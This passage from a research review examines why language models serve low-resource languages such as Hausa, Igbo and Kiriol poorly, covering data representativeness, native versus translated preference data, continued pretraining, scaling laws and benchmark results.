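- Dialect and register: the text comes from one region, or in one script or level of formality.
- Subject matter: it covers few of the things that speakers talk and ask about.
- Local knowledge: it covers the right subjects, but with facts and institutions from elsewhere.
- Judgement: the people or machines that pick the better answer have different preferences from the speakers.

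Tests often miss these failures because the tests are translations too. According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), only about 20% of test data for the least-resourced languages is native, compared with about 40% for the best-resourced.

### Dialect and register

Hausa has several dialects and more than 94 million speakers across West and Central Africa. All the Hausa in *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech translation dataset for Nigerian languages, comes from the city of Kano and its dominant dialect. Adding more hours of speech from Kano would not make the dataset much more representative of speakers in Niger.

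Script also affects how well data represents a language's speakers. For the safety study *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), Cohere's research lab paid native speakers to write harmful prompts in eight languages. The Hindi speakers wrote theirs in Latin letters, as many Indians do online, but the team converted the prompts with Google Translate, so the resulting Hindi data doesn't look like what the speakers typed.

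A dataset's quality can also differ between scripts. *IndicTalk* (2026) provides conversations in nine Indian languages in both native and Latin script, and speakers rated ten conversations in each version from 1 to 5. The native script scored higher in eight languages (4.3 versus 3.0 in Kannada, for example), but the Latin script scored higher in Hindi (4.4 versus 4.0).

*Bhaasha, Bhasa, Zaban* (2025) points out that some South Asian languages have a literary form that differs from everyday speech, so literary text doesn't suit every task. In other places, people speak their language but seldom write it. In *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen*, González Senosiain (2026) quotes a speaker at a summit in Accra who called language technology in Ghana a voice problem, not a text problem.

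### Subject matter

Guinea-Bissau Creole, or Kiriol, has about 350,000 native speakers and 1.5 million other speakers, but almost all its public text is religious. Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) collected 38,578 Kiriol sentences with English and Portuguese translations for *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*. Of these, 77% came from the Bible, 18% from Jehovah's Witnesses publications and only 4% from a dictionary.

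The team trained translation models from scratch and tested them on 1,000 everyday sentences from the dictionary, such as one about a grandfather's heart attack. Models trained on the Bible and a Jehovah's Witnesses magazine averaged 4.2 BLEU, which is close to useless. Adding 300 to 600 other dictionary sentences, less than 2% of the training set, raised the score by 4.0 to 6.7 points, depending on how many the team added and how often it repeated them.

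Some of that gain may come from the dictionary's short, simple style, because the added sentences and the test came from the same book. A native speaker who rated a sample of the translations saw hardly any improvement, probably because they were all still poor. A few hundred sentences on everyday subjects helped far more than you would expect from so few, but the translator was still not usable.

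Work on other African languages found the same weakness. In *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), translation models trained only on religious text did much worse on news. Adding news to the training data also improved translation of other kinds of text.

Religious text may also carry the outlook of a faith that most speakers don't share, a risk that *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022) raises. Most Hausa speakers are Muslim, for example. There is some evidence that the risk is small for speech recognition. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) found little religious bias in the output of recognisers trained on New Testament readings. But a recogniser only transcribes speech, while an assistant composes its own responses, so bias in the training text can affect an assistant's output in more ways.

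Encyclopedia text covers more subjects, but it is written in one impersonal style and contains few requests or conversations. In small languages, it may not have been written by native speakers. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40 to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) notes that native speakers can find such text incomprehensible.

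### Local knowledge

A request translated from English into grammatical Hausa can still be about an American institution. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, when they used Google Translate to turn 10,000 English safety examples into Hausa. People then corrected the grammar and formality of 3,000 translations, restored harmful meanings that the software had softened, and replaced Western organisations and situations with local ones. The other 7,000 translations were not edited.

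The team also dropped four of the original 19 categories of harm, including copyright and privacy violations, because it considered them Western concerns or of little local importance. Researchers who adapt data to a culture rely on their own judgement of what its members care about, and some Hausa speakers might disagree about privacy.

Part of this work can be automated. *The Art of Asking* (2025) instructs a model to replace incidental foreign places with local equivalents. This works when the place is only background, but if someone asks how to sue an employer, changing the name of the court is not enough because the procedure will be different too.

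More text may not supply the missing knowledge, because people seldom write down what everyone around them knows. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected questions about Arab, Chinese and Japanese culture and asked native speakers which ones they could answer without looking anything up. They also searched Google for each question, had GPT-4o score the content of the top ten pages from 1 to 10, and kept the highest score.

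| Type of question | Speakers knew the answer | Best web page |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese social norms | 96% | 2.7 |
| Chinese everyday common sense | 100% | 2.9 |
| Chinese language and proverbs | 56% | 6.5 |
| Arab social norms | 100% | 2.3 |
| Arab everyday common sense | 90% | 3.0 |
| Arab language and proverbs | 20% | 7.2 |

In Chinese and Arabic, web pages scored lowest on the types of question that speakers answered most confidently. In Japanese, web pages scored around 3 on every type of question, so this pattern did not appear. Where the pattern holds, asking a few speakers would add more than crawling more pages.

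The gap is probably wider for peoples whose history is mostly oral. Chukura (2026), in *African cultures and languages deserve to be digitised*, asked Claude for the history of the Shilluk of South Sudan and received a few short, simplified paragraphs.

A model may also have learned a local fact but misinterpret the question in Hausa. *NaijaFacts* (2026) separates missing knowledge from poor comprehension by testing models on the same Nigerian facts in English, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin. A model that fails even when the question is in English probably hasn't learned the fact. In one version of the test, the question stays in the local language but the model answers in English.

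### Whose judgements count as better

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is the best-known attempt to collect preferences from many countries. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated their answers. Of these, 600 formed samples matched to the British and American populations, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later project that uses the data. Because PRISM recruited only English speakers, it can't show which of two Kamba answers a Kamba speaker would prefer, though it can show how a Kenyan's views differ from an American's.

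Ordinary fine-tuning may blur such differences. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that a one-billion-parameter Llama model's internal activity for PRISM's preferred and rejected answers was clearly distinct after pretraining but much less so after standard fine-tuning. This finding covers only the internal activity of one small model, and the model's own answers may not have changed in the same way.

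Comparisons can also miss people's preferences when the answers on offer are too similar, because people can't choose a view that none of the answers expresses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. The team therefore prompted models for deliberately different answers and collected 233,319 comparisons of them.

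Speakers of the same language also disagree with each other. For *Are Generative Language Models Multicultural?* (2024), 18 participants judged 37 ChatGPT answers about Hausa culture and emotions. On average, 8.2 participants thought a native speaker might give such an answer, and 5.2 thought not.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreement in Malaysia, where people can date independence to 1957, for Malaya, or to 1963, when Sabah and Sarawak joined to form Malaysia. Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Three of them saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, so training on a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted.

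However, that figure is weak evidence of cultural disagreement and mainly shows that participants found most of the answers acceptable. They accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority answers.

RLHF can make an assistant use the majority's preferred word almost every time, even when speakers are split. Suppose 70% of Hausa raters prefer a Kano word and 30% prefer the word used in their own region. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes scores the Kano word higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, ideal RLHF multiplies the odds of the Kano word by e^(0.85/0.1), or nearly 5,000, so the assistant would hardly ever use the other word.

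### Native and borrowed preferences compared

Most developers take their preference data from English. Most open DPO datasets are 96 to 99% English, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025). *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) translated 150,000 English preference examples into Hebrew for its Hebrew model.

Guo and colleagues tested what native speakers' preferences add to training. Nine models answered native speakers' cultural questions, and native speakers rated how well each answer suited the culture. The team then trained four models of seven to nine billion parameters on the best and worst answers to each question, using 644 questions in Arabic, 1,513 in Chinese and 757 in Japanese. It also trained the four models on other preference data, and tested them on 150 new cultural questions per language. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10, and its scores correlated with native speakers' ratings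 at 0.93.

The table shows the average change over the four models.

| Training data | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural questions, native judgements | +0.45 | +0.48 | +0.22 |
| Cultural questions, model's own signals | +0.41 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| General requests, human judgements (HelpSteer3) | not tested | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| General requests, translated (UltraFeedback) | +0.34 | +0.08 | not tested |
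| General requests, translated (OpenOrca) | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.21 |

Native judgements gave the best average in every language, but the gains were under half a point on a ten-point scale. The subject of the questions seems to matter at least as much as who judged the answers. HelpSteer3 contains human judgements not translated from English, yet it lowered the scores, while cultural questions helped even when the preferences came from the model. The second row used a different training method, MAPO, so the comparison isn't exact. Models with little knowledge of a culture also gained little. Mistral 7B, the weakest of the four, rose by only 0.01 in Japanese.

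To study local knowledge in safety training, Aakanksha and colleagues had native speakers write roughly 900 harmful prompts in each language and mark each harm as global (recognisable anywhere) or local. One local prompt was a question about why the Badjao should not be educated. This is worse than it looks to an outsider because the Philippine school system has left out this indigenous group. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local.

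The team trained Cohere's Aya 23 in six of the eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. A model wrote variations on 100 native prompts per language, and GPT-4, rather than native speakers, picked the better of two answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after SFT and DPO.

| Safety examples used in training | Local test prompts | Global test prompts |
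|---|---|---|
| Global harms only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local harms only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Local examples alone gave the best results, even on global harms. But adding global examples removed the advantage, which is hard to explain, and the three versions differed by less than two points after SFT without DPO. The benefit of local examples is therefore uncertain.

GPT-4 also measured the harm, marking 14.4% of the trained model's answers to a sample of prompts as harmful, while native speakers marked 30.5%. Because GPT-4 had also chosen the training preferences, any harm it didn't recognise could remain after training and go undetected in the test.

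None of the eight languages in these two training experiments is low-resource. Arabic, Chinese and Japanese are among the seven languages in Joshi and colleagues' top class. Hausa is a better test because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a cut-off for low-resource languages that *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) finds in several papers. Lemofouet and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on their Hausa examples, and Gemini scored the quality of the Hausa in the trained model's refusals from 0 to 1.

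| Training | Language quality of refusals | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 9.6% |
| SFT on 3,000 corrected examples | 0.24 | 40.5% |
| SFT on all 10,000 examples | 0.35 | 24.5% |
| SFT, then DPO, 3,000 corrected examples | 0.02 | 11.0% |
| SFT, then DPO, all 10,000 examples | 0.04 | 11.0% |

All five versions, including the untrained one, refused every harmful request, though the untrained version's refusals were mostly in very poor Hausa. Adding 7,000 uncorrected translations to the SFT data improved both measures. The larger set had more than three times as many examples, so this improvement doesn't show that correction by speakers has no benefit. A fair test would compare the same 3,000 examples with and without correction.

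DPO made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones but undid almost all the improvement in its Hausa. DPO rewards the difference between two answers, neither of which has to be fluent. Even in this experiment, no Hausa speaker scored the results.

### Whether English preferences are good enough for most requests

Many requests, such as doing a sum, fixing code or summarising a document, have little to do with culture, and the correct answer to a sum is the same in Hausa as in English. A team could therefore reuse English preference data for nearly everything and have its native speakers work on the rest.

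The Aya Dataset gives some idea of how much native data might not be about culture. When Guo and colleagues searched its native examples for cultural questions, they kept only 3% of the Arabic examples (457 of 14,210), 18% of the Japanese and 27% of the Chinese. Skills also transfer between languages, as *GRPO Beyond English* showed for reasoning. A 2025 study by Hong and colleagues reported that reward models trained on English can transfer too, and Zhang and colleagues relied on that study when they designed CroCo.

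On simple questions, machine judges often agree with native speakers. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers checked a Gemma model's labels of which answers were refusals. They agreed with 93 to 96% of the labels in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, but only 79% in Telugu, where the model mislabeled compliant answers as refusals. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators and GPT-4o sorted answers into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Their agreement was more moderate, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

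*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models matched people's moral judgements best in English, even when native speakers had given those judgements in their own languages. This suggests that models reason better in English, but it doesn't mean that English speakers' values suit everyone.

Native-speaking judges seem to be needed for more than cultural requests. In the Indonesian comparisons that Wiyono and colleagues collected, machine judges did not consistently agree with speakers more on culturally neutral tasks. Native speakers wrote or adapted 522 prompts and judged the answers, which gave 4,099 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 12 machine judges, picked the speakers' choice 82% of the time in creative writing and 81% in mathematics, but only 71% in summaries, 69% in coding and 58% in translation.

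Some of these errors have nothing to do with Indonesian, because two correct programs may differ only in matters of taste, which are hard to predict in any language. In *Beyond Correctness*, the best reward model matched people's choices between equally correct texts 62.5% of the time, with no consistent difference between English and Chinese.

The share of local requests may also be larger than the Aya examples suggest, since volunteers wrote them for a dataset rather than because they needed an answer. The LINGUA Africa programme funds projects for uses such as health, farming and justice (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*). Advice about crops, clinics or courts depends on local facts, although few people would call it cultural. English preferences are probably good enough for correctness, format and clear refusals in languages that the judge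 reads well. There is much less reason to trust them on wording or local advice, and there is hardly any evidence from languages such as Igbo.

### Annotators, pay and consent

Native speakers' judgements can also be unrepresentative if they come from very few people. Two Arabic speakers, two Chinese speakers and five Japanese speakers rated the answers for CARE, and nine others checked a sample. They agreed closely, but two people can't represent the whole Arab world. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that their Indonesian annotators came from a narrow section of the population.

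Trained annotators are harder to find in smaller languages. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset, used three annotators each for Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, with backgrounds in fields such as linguistics and translation. Their training makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the annotators different from most speakers. *AfriGuard* covers ten African languages, selected partly because qualified annotators were available. This rule is sensible, but it leaves out the languages with the greatest shortage of annotators.

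Pay affects who takes part and on what terms. Chua and colleagues paid participants in line with Malaysia's minimum wage. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that underpaid data workers in Kenya have organised through the Data Labelers Association.

Communities may also want a say in what happens to their data. In *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (2026), Nigatu reports on a workshop whose participants wanted direct economic benefits for communities, and argues that control over data is too narrow a goal without control over computing and funding. Regulators are working on part of the problem. According to AIthropology Lab's *Accra and the struggle to build African AI* (2026), the head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission chairs a group drafting an African model for moving data across borders.

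Rowe and colleagues give their Kiriol data only to academic researchers who ask for it, partly for copyright reasons and partly to stop developers from putting it into large multilingual models without consent. This gives more control over a scarce resource but also keeps its everyday sentences out of commercial assistants that Kiriol speakers might use.

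## Whether more native text, larger models or more fine-tuning helps most

Researchers can find out which input most limits performance by changing one at a time and keeping the others fixed. Few have done so because pretraining is expensive, but several experiments in African languages come close.

### Adding native text

In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six open models on about 26 billion tokens, mostly web text in 20 African languages. They repeated the smaller languages' text a few times, which turned 318 million tokens of Igbo, for example, into about a billion. They also added code, mathematics, text in four large languages and 324 million tokens that GPT-4.1 had translated into African languages.

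The team tested each model before and after this training on seven tasks, including translation, school mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | Distinct native text, tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 93 million | 25.8 → 45.3 | 41.4 → 54.5 | 28.4 → 55.1 |
| Igbo | 318 million | 37.5 → 47.2 | 52.8 → 55.8 | 25.6 → 54.8 |
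| Hausa | 500 million | 41.0 → 50.3 | 57.8 → 60.4 | 24.6 → 61.7 |
| Swahili | 2.9 billion | 48.7 → 55.0 | 66.8 → 66.3 | 47.3 → 68.2 |

Gains were generally largest where the model had been weakest. Gemma already handled Swahili well and gained nothing from another billion tokens of it, but it gained 13 points in Oromo from 93 million tokens of distinct text. That much text can therefore make a large difference, but most languages in the AfirkaLLM harvest have far less.

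The mixture also included code, mathematics and translations, so these gains don't come from native text alone. A follow-up experiment better isolates the effect of native text. The team started from Qwen 3.5 4B, a newer model, and tested it in Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, which were not among the 20 languages.

| Training of Qwen 3.5 4B | Average in the five languages |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3 |
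| Text in the 20 other African languages | 32.0 |
| The same, with five times as much code and mathematics | 32.0 |
| The same, with text in 30 more languages, including these five | 48.6 |

Billions of tokens in other African languages did not improve performance in these five, even though Lingala and Luganda are Bantu languages like Swahili and Zulu. Adding text in the five languages themselves raised the translation score from 24.1 to 56.3 and the mathematics score from 8.1 to 21.1. The average for the original 20 languages stayed at 58.3. This is strong evidence that the lack of native text was the main limit on performance in these five languages, at least for a model of this size.

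Gains sometimes transferred to other languages. The adapted Qwen 3 models gained 2.7 and 4.4 points in African languages they had not been trained on, possibly because some of those languages had relatives in the training data. These gains are much smaller than those from training on text in the language itself.

An independent Swahili test, Cohere Labs' *NILEAGI-SUB*, supports the same conclusion. It uses 2,569 school-exam questions, on which guessing would score about 22%. Qwen 3.5 4B scored 35.4%, and a version further trained on African text scored 50.3%. But Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model without this extra training, scored 54.8%, so choosing a better starting model helped at least as much. The testers warn that the comparison does not cleanly isolate cause and effect.

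### What the added text contains

More native text does not help every skill. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B without code, mathematics or translations in the data, it translated much better, but its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell slightly. They suspect that training on so much web text about a narrow range of subjects weakened the model's reasoning somewhat.

*Lugha-Llama* (2025), an earlier adaptation project, also suggests that the subject matter of the text is important. The project continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 10 billion tokens. In one experiment, 200 million tokens of English educational text translated into Swahili gave better results than existing Swahili corpora. This favours synthetic text, but the advantage probably came from the educational content, and a model can learn facts from a translation without learning to write natural Swahili.

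Training a model on more text in one language can also make it worse in others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers try to prevent this by mixing in text from languages the model already handles. The blog post *Lugha-Llama* describes mixtures with 40% English text and 60% from a multilingual African collection. Yu and colleagues included about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, but Llama's average score in English and French still fell from 61.5 to 55.2. Qwen 3 8B's fell only from 76.0 to 74.8. A team that adapts a model to Igbo should therefore check its English too, especially if users switch between the two.

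### Native text compared with fine-tuning

Google publishes Gemma 3 in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Yu and colleagues tested both, which lets us compare fine-tuning with added text from the same starting point. The table shows averages over African languages in their training set.

| Gemma 3 12B | Translation | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 |
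| Google's instruction tuning | 47.8 | 36.5 | 46.8 |
| Added text without code, mathematics or synthetic data | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 |
| Full mixture of added text | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 |

Fine-tuning improved mathematics more than added text did, but added text was better for translation. The rival view of transfer would predict this, since a model can reuse a method for solving word problems that it learned in English but cannot learn the vocabulary needed to translate into Oromo that way. Neither fine-tuning nor added text improved general knowledge by even half a point.

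The test format probably understates the benefit of fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues put several worked examples in each prompt because a model with only pretraining may not respond properly to a request without them. Learning to respond to such requests is one of the main benefits of instruction tuning, so a real user would notice a bigger improvement than the table suggests.

Another comparison used fine-tuning data in the African languages themselves. An earlier team had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 4,060 health documents translated between English and Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Yu and colleagues compared that model with their own Llama, which was trained on billions of tokens but none of these documents. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the characters in a translation match those in a reference translation.

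| Llama 3.1 8B | From English into the five languages | From the five languages into English |
|---|---|---|
| Before either training | 17.9 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuned on 4,060 documents | 47.8 | 68.0 |
| Continued pretraining on about 26 billion tokens | 58.5 | 57.3 |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand documents improved translation into the African languages by about three-quarters as much as training on billions of tokens of ordinary text. It improved translation out of them by more, and in Yoruba it did better in both directions. This is the best result for fine-tuning in any of these comparisons, but it is narrow because the fine-tuning documents came from the same health collection as the test, while the other model had to generalise from ordinary text. Llama's low starting scores may also partly reflect trouble with the task of translating a whole document, which fine-tuning would quickly correct.

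Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's command of a language. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares pretrained and fine-tuned versions of models from six families on a two-choice test. The pretrained versions did better at every resource level, by a larger margin in languages with less text. This fits the drop in Gemma's translation score after instruction tuning.

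### The same fine-tuning on different pretrained models

If fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities learned in pretraining, the same fine-tuning data should work better on a model pretrained on more text in the target language. Several experiments described earlier support this.

- After Lundin and colleagues' reinforcement learning on Swahili mathematics, the model with added African text did better than the ordinary Qwen 3 of the same size.
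- Kew and colleagues' small instruction sets worked much better in Greek and Hindi on Llama 3 than on Llama 2, which had less pretraining text.
- In the Nordic experiments that used grammar parsers as judges, pretraining on Nordic text mattered more than model size.

In Swahili, the model with added African text gained about four times as many points as the ordinary model, but it started well behind. Much of the difference in gains is probably catching up, since the ordinary model had already had instruction tuning and the reward required a strict format. The final scores are more informative, and the model with added text finished about 14 points ahead. It needed both the added text and the reward training to do well.

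Shen and colleagues' comparison is the main exception, since extra multilingual pretraining lowered the harmful rate by the same small amount in both of their language groups. Safety training may depend less on a model's proficiency in the language than mathematics does, or there may have been too little added text to matter.

There is less evidence on preference data. A good test would train two versions of a model, one already trained on additional Igbo text and one not, on the same comparisons of Igbo answers. If the comparisons helped only the first version, the lack of Igbo text would be the limiting factor. If they helped both equally, preference data would be useful even without the additional text.

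### Native text compared with model size

Larger models generally do better, but how much better depends on their pretraining data. The next table uses Yu and colleagues' main results for the 20 African languages. The translation scores differ from those in the earlier Gemma table because the team ran the tests with different software.

| Model | Translation | School mathematics | General knowledge | Average of seven tests |
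|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.4 | 10.2 | 33.9 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B with added text | 55.0 | 14.9 | 36.7 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.1 | 25.2 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.4 | 35.4 | 55.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.2 | 8.3 | 33.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B with added text | 59.8 | 33.1 | 43.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 23.8 | 16.6 | 39.7 | 40.3 |

For Gemma, tripling the size raised the average by 14.5 points, and adding text raised it by 7.6. For Qwen, more than tripling the size raised it by 8.8 points, and adding text raised it by 23.4. This is probably because Google trained Gemma on many languages from the start, whereas Qwen 3 officially supported few African ones. A larger model makes better use of the Hausa text it has read, so extra size helps less when it has read little.

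The larger Gemma models were far ahead in mathematics and general knowledge, but the four-billion-parameter model with added text translated better than the ordinary 27-billion-parameter model.

Google trained the larger Gemma models on more tokens than the smaller ones, so the 14.5-point difference overstates the effect of size alone.

Yu and colleagues conclude that strong general ability is a better starting point than wide language coverage. Their best model, Qwen 3 14B with added text, averaged 63.6, ahead of Gemma 3 27B, despite starting 20 points behind. Qwen could already reason, but it needed text in African languages before it could do so in Hausa or Igbo. Part of its gain in mathematics may also come from the mathematical text in the training mixture.

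### What multilingual scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted one to 774 runs with models of 10 million to eight billion parameters. Its core is

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the effective amount of text in the target language. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict every next word. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Making the model larger shrinks only the second term. If the third term is large because there is little text, a larger model will soon stop helping.

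The effective amount of text has three parts:

D = own text + Σ τ_i · (text in language i) + τ_other · (all other text)

Each τ is the number of target-language tokens that one token of another language is worth in training. If τ for Indonesian were 0.2, a billion tokens of Indonesian would help a model learn Malay as much as 200 million tokens of Malay. A negative τ would mean that training on the other language makes the model worse at the target language.

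Repeated text counts for less than new text. If U is the amount of distinct text and the model sees D_t tokens in total, the formula counts them as

U · [1 + (1 − exp(−λ(D_t/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how fast the value of repetition fades. With λ = 0.5, for example, a second pass would be worth 79% as much as new text, and endless repetition could never be worth more than three times the original corpus.

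*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that training can usefully make 15 to 20 passes over a small corpus when it is mixed with plenty of other text, compared with about four when the corpus is used alone. The best number depends on the size of the corpus and of the model. Some of the experiments simulated scarcity by limiting German to 50 million tokens, so the text was probably cleaner than most Wolof text. Still, Yu and colleagues used at most about four passes, and their smallest languages might have gained from more.

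### How much other languages can replace

Longpre and colleagues measured transfer by training two-billion-parameter models on one language alone, then on an equal mixture of two. If the first model reaches some loss after 42 billion tokens and the mixed model needs T billion to match it in the same language, the transfer score is

score = 2 − T/42

A score of 0 means the mixed model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the second language contributed nothing. If it needed 63 billion, the score would be 0.5. The model would then have used 31.5 billion tokens of each language, and the second language would have replaced 10.5 billion tokens of the target language, one for every three tokens of the second language used.

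A typical second language slowed learning, with an average score of −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. But closely related languages, such as Indonesian and Malay or Swedish and Norwegian, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language. The team measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals.

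Transfer also often ran in only one direction, so a language that benefits from Chinese may not help Chinese. Developers can't choose partner languages by language family alone, which is consistent with the small and inconsistent gains Katz and colleagues saw when they added German and Hebrew to Yiddish.

These scores measure how well a model predicts text, and English may help in other ways. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), which treats Arabic as the scarce language, argues that text in a language with more data can give a model abilities it can't learn from the scarce corpus. The loss on Arabic text would not fully reflect these abilities. The mathematics scores of the adapted Qwen models may be an example.

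When one model covers many languages, they compete for the same parameters and performance suffers, a problem known as the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages without losing performance in any of them takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs about 32% less text because of transfer between languages. This helps a language that is slightly short of text, but does little for one that has a million tokens and needs a hundred million. The estimate also assumes equal amounts of text in every language and ignores repetition.

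### Building a model from scratch

A team with native text can continue training an existing model on it or train a new one. In Longpre and colleagues' runs with two-billion-parameter models, starting from a multilingual model was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Even 144 billion tokens would take about 450 passes through Yu and colleagues' Igbo corpus, and training from scratch could need more to overtake a stronger starting model. For Igbo, adapting an existing model therefore looks like the better choice.

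Vambo AI, a South African startup, nevertheless took the other route with MORENA, a 1.5-billion-parameter model released in September 2026. It covers Shona, Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Xhosa, Kinyarwanda, Setswana, Afrikaans, Ndebele, Nigerian Pidgin, English and French. Training on many languages together gives the model more text than any one of them could supply.

Headlines about MORENA, such as *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (Udinmwen, 2026), are based on the developer's figures. *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the main ones. MORENA scored 1.408 bits per byte on African text, the best of 26 models, and beat a 12-billion-parameter Gemma that needs about 11 times as much computation. It also did better than Lugha-Llama, which is more than five times its size, in eight of its 12 languages. Training took about 22,000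 hours on A100 graphics processors and cost an estimated $40,000.

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 1.408 means that the model gave each byte an average probability of about 38%. The measure can fairly compare models that split words differently. But it tests what pretraining trains, so a model can score well and still fail to answer a question or get a fact right. Models also score better when their training text resembles the test text. MORENA's result shows that a small model with the right text can predict Hausa or Igbo better than a much larger general one, but not that MORENA is the better assistant. Vambo AI recommends fine-tuning the model before use.

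The company's co-founder, Isheanesu Misi, also calls MORENA the largest open African model trained from scratch, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). This appears to be wrong, because *Aura-2B*, another open model trained from scratch, has nearly 1.8 billion parameters and covers 37 African languages.

The AfirkaLLM project may provide more controlled experiments. In October 2026, Data Science for Social Impact published a post describing its corpus and said a second part would report the results of training on it, including the effect of a "temper lever" meant to reduce the imbalance between languages. Developers often do this by sampling each language in proportion to a power of its size. With a power of one half, a language with a hundredth as much text as Afrikaans would appear a tenth as often. This gives smaller languages a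 larger share of the training data, but the model also repeats their text more.

### What the largest models can do

The main objection to the idea that scarce text limits performance is that the leading commercial and open models have improved a great deal in languages whose supply of public text has hardly grown. This suggests that larger models and better training can make up for missing text.

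*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested about 120 models on what a teacher needs to know about a language to teach children to read it. Frontier models scored over 90% in both English and Swahili. Among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the top two scores were 91.7% and 73.0% in English, and 51.9% and 40.7% in Swahili. Models small enough for a phone or tablet averaged 47% in English and 24% in Swahili. The English and Swahili questions were not the same, so the exact differences mean little, but scale clearly matters more in Swahili. The gap between the languages is larger among the small models that a poorly funded school could run on its own devices.

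Translation provides the clearest record of change over time. In *M-GATE* (2026), which covers 82 model configurations, the average score over successive releases rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource languages, narrowing the gap from 0.49 to 0.34. Some of the narrowing occurred because high-resource languages had little room to improve, but the low-resource gain is large by itself. The best recent models score about 0.74 in low-resource languages.

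The gap remains wider when a model has to write the language as well as read it. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) describes a test in which a model translates text through other languages and back, so that errors accumulate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 for high-resource languages, 91.6 for medium-resource ones and 79.4 for low-resource ones. The next-best model for low-resource languages, a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, scored 64.4. Both models are very large, so size alone can't explain the 15-point difference.

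The gap is smaller in reading comprehension. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in different languages and measured how much lower their answers scored than with English evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was 0.063 in Joshi and colleagues' class 4, which has plenty of text, and 0.104 in class 0, which has virtually none. Portuguese, which has no shortage of text, still lost 0.061, more than half the loss in class 0. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score (0.489) but also the largest average loss (0.101).

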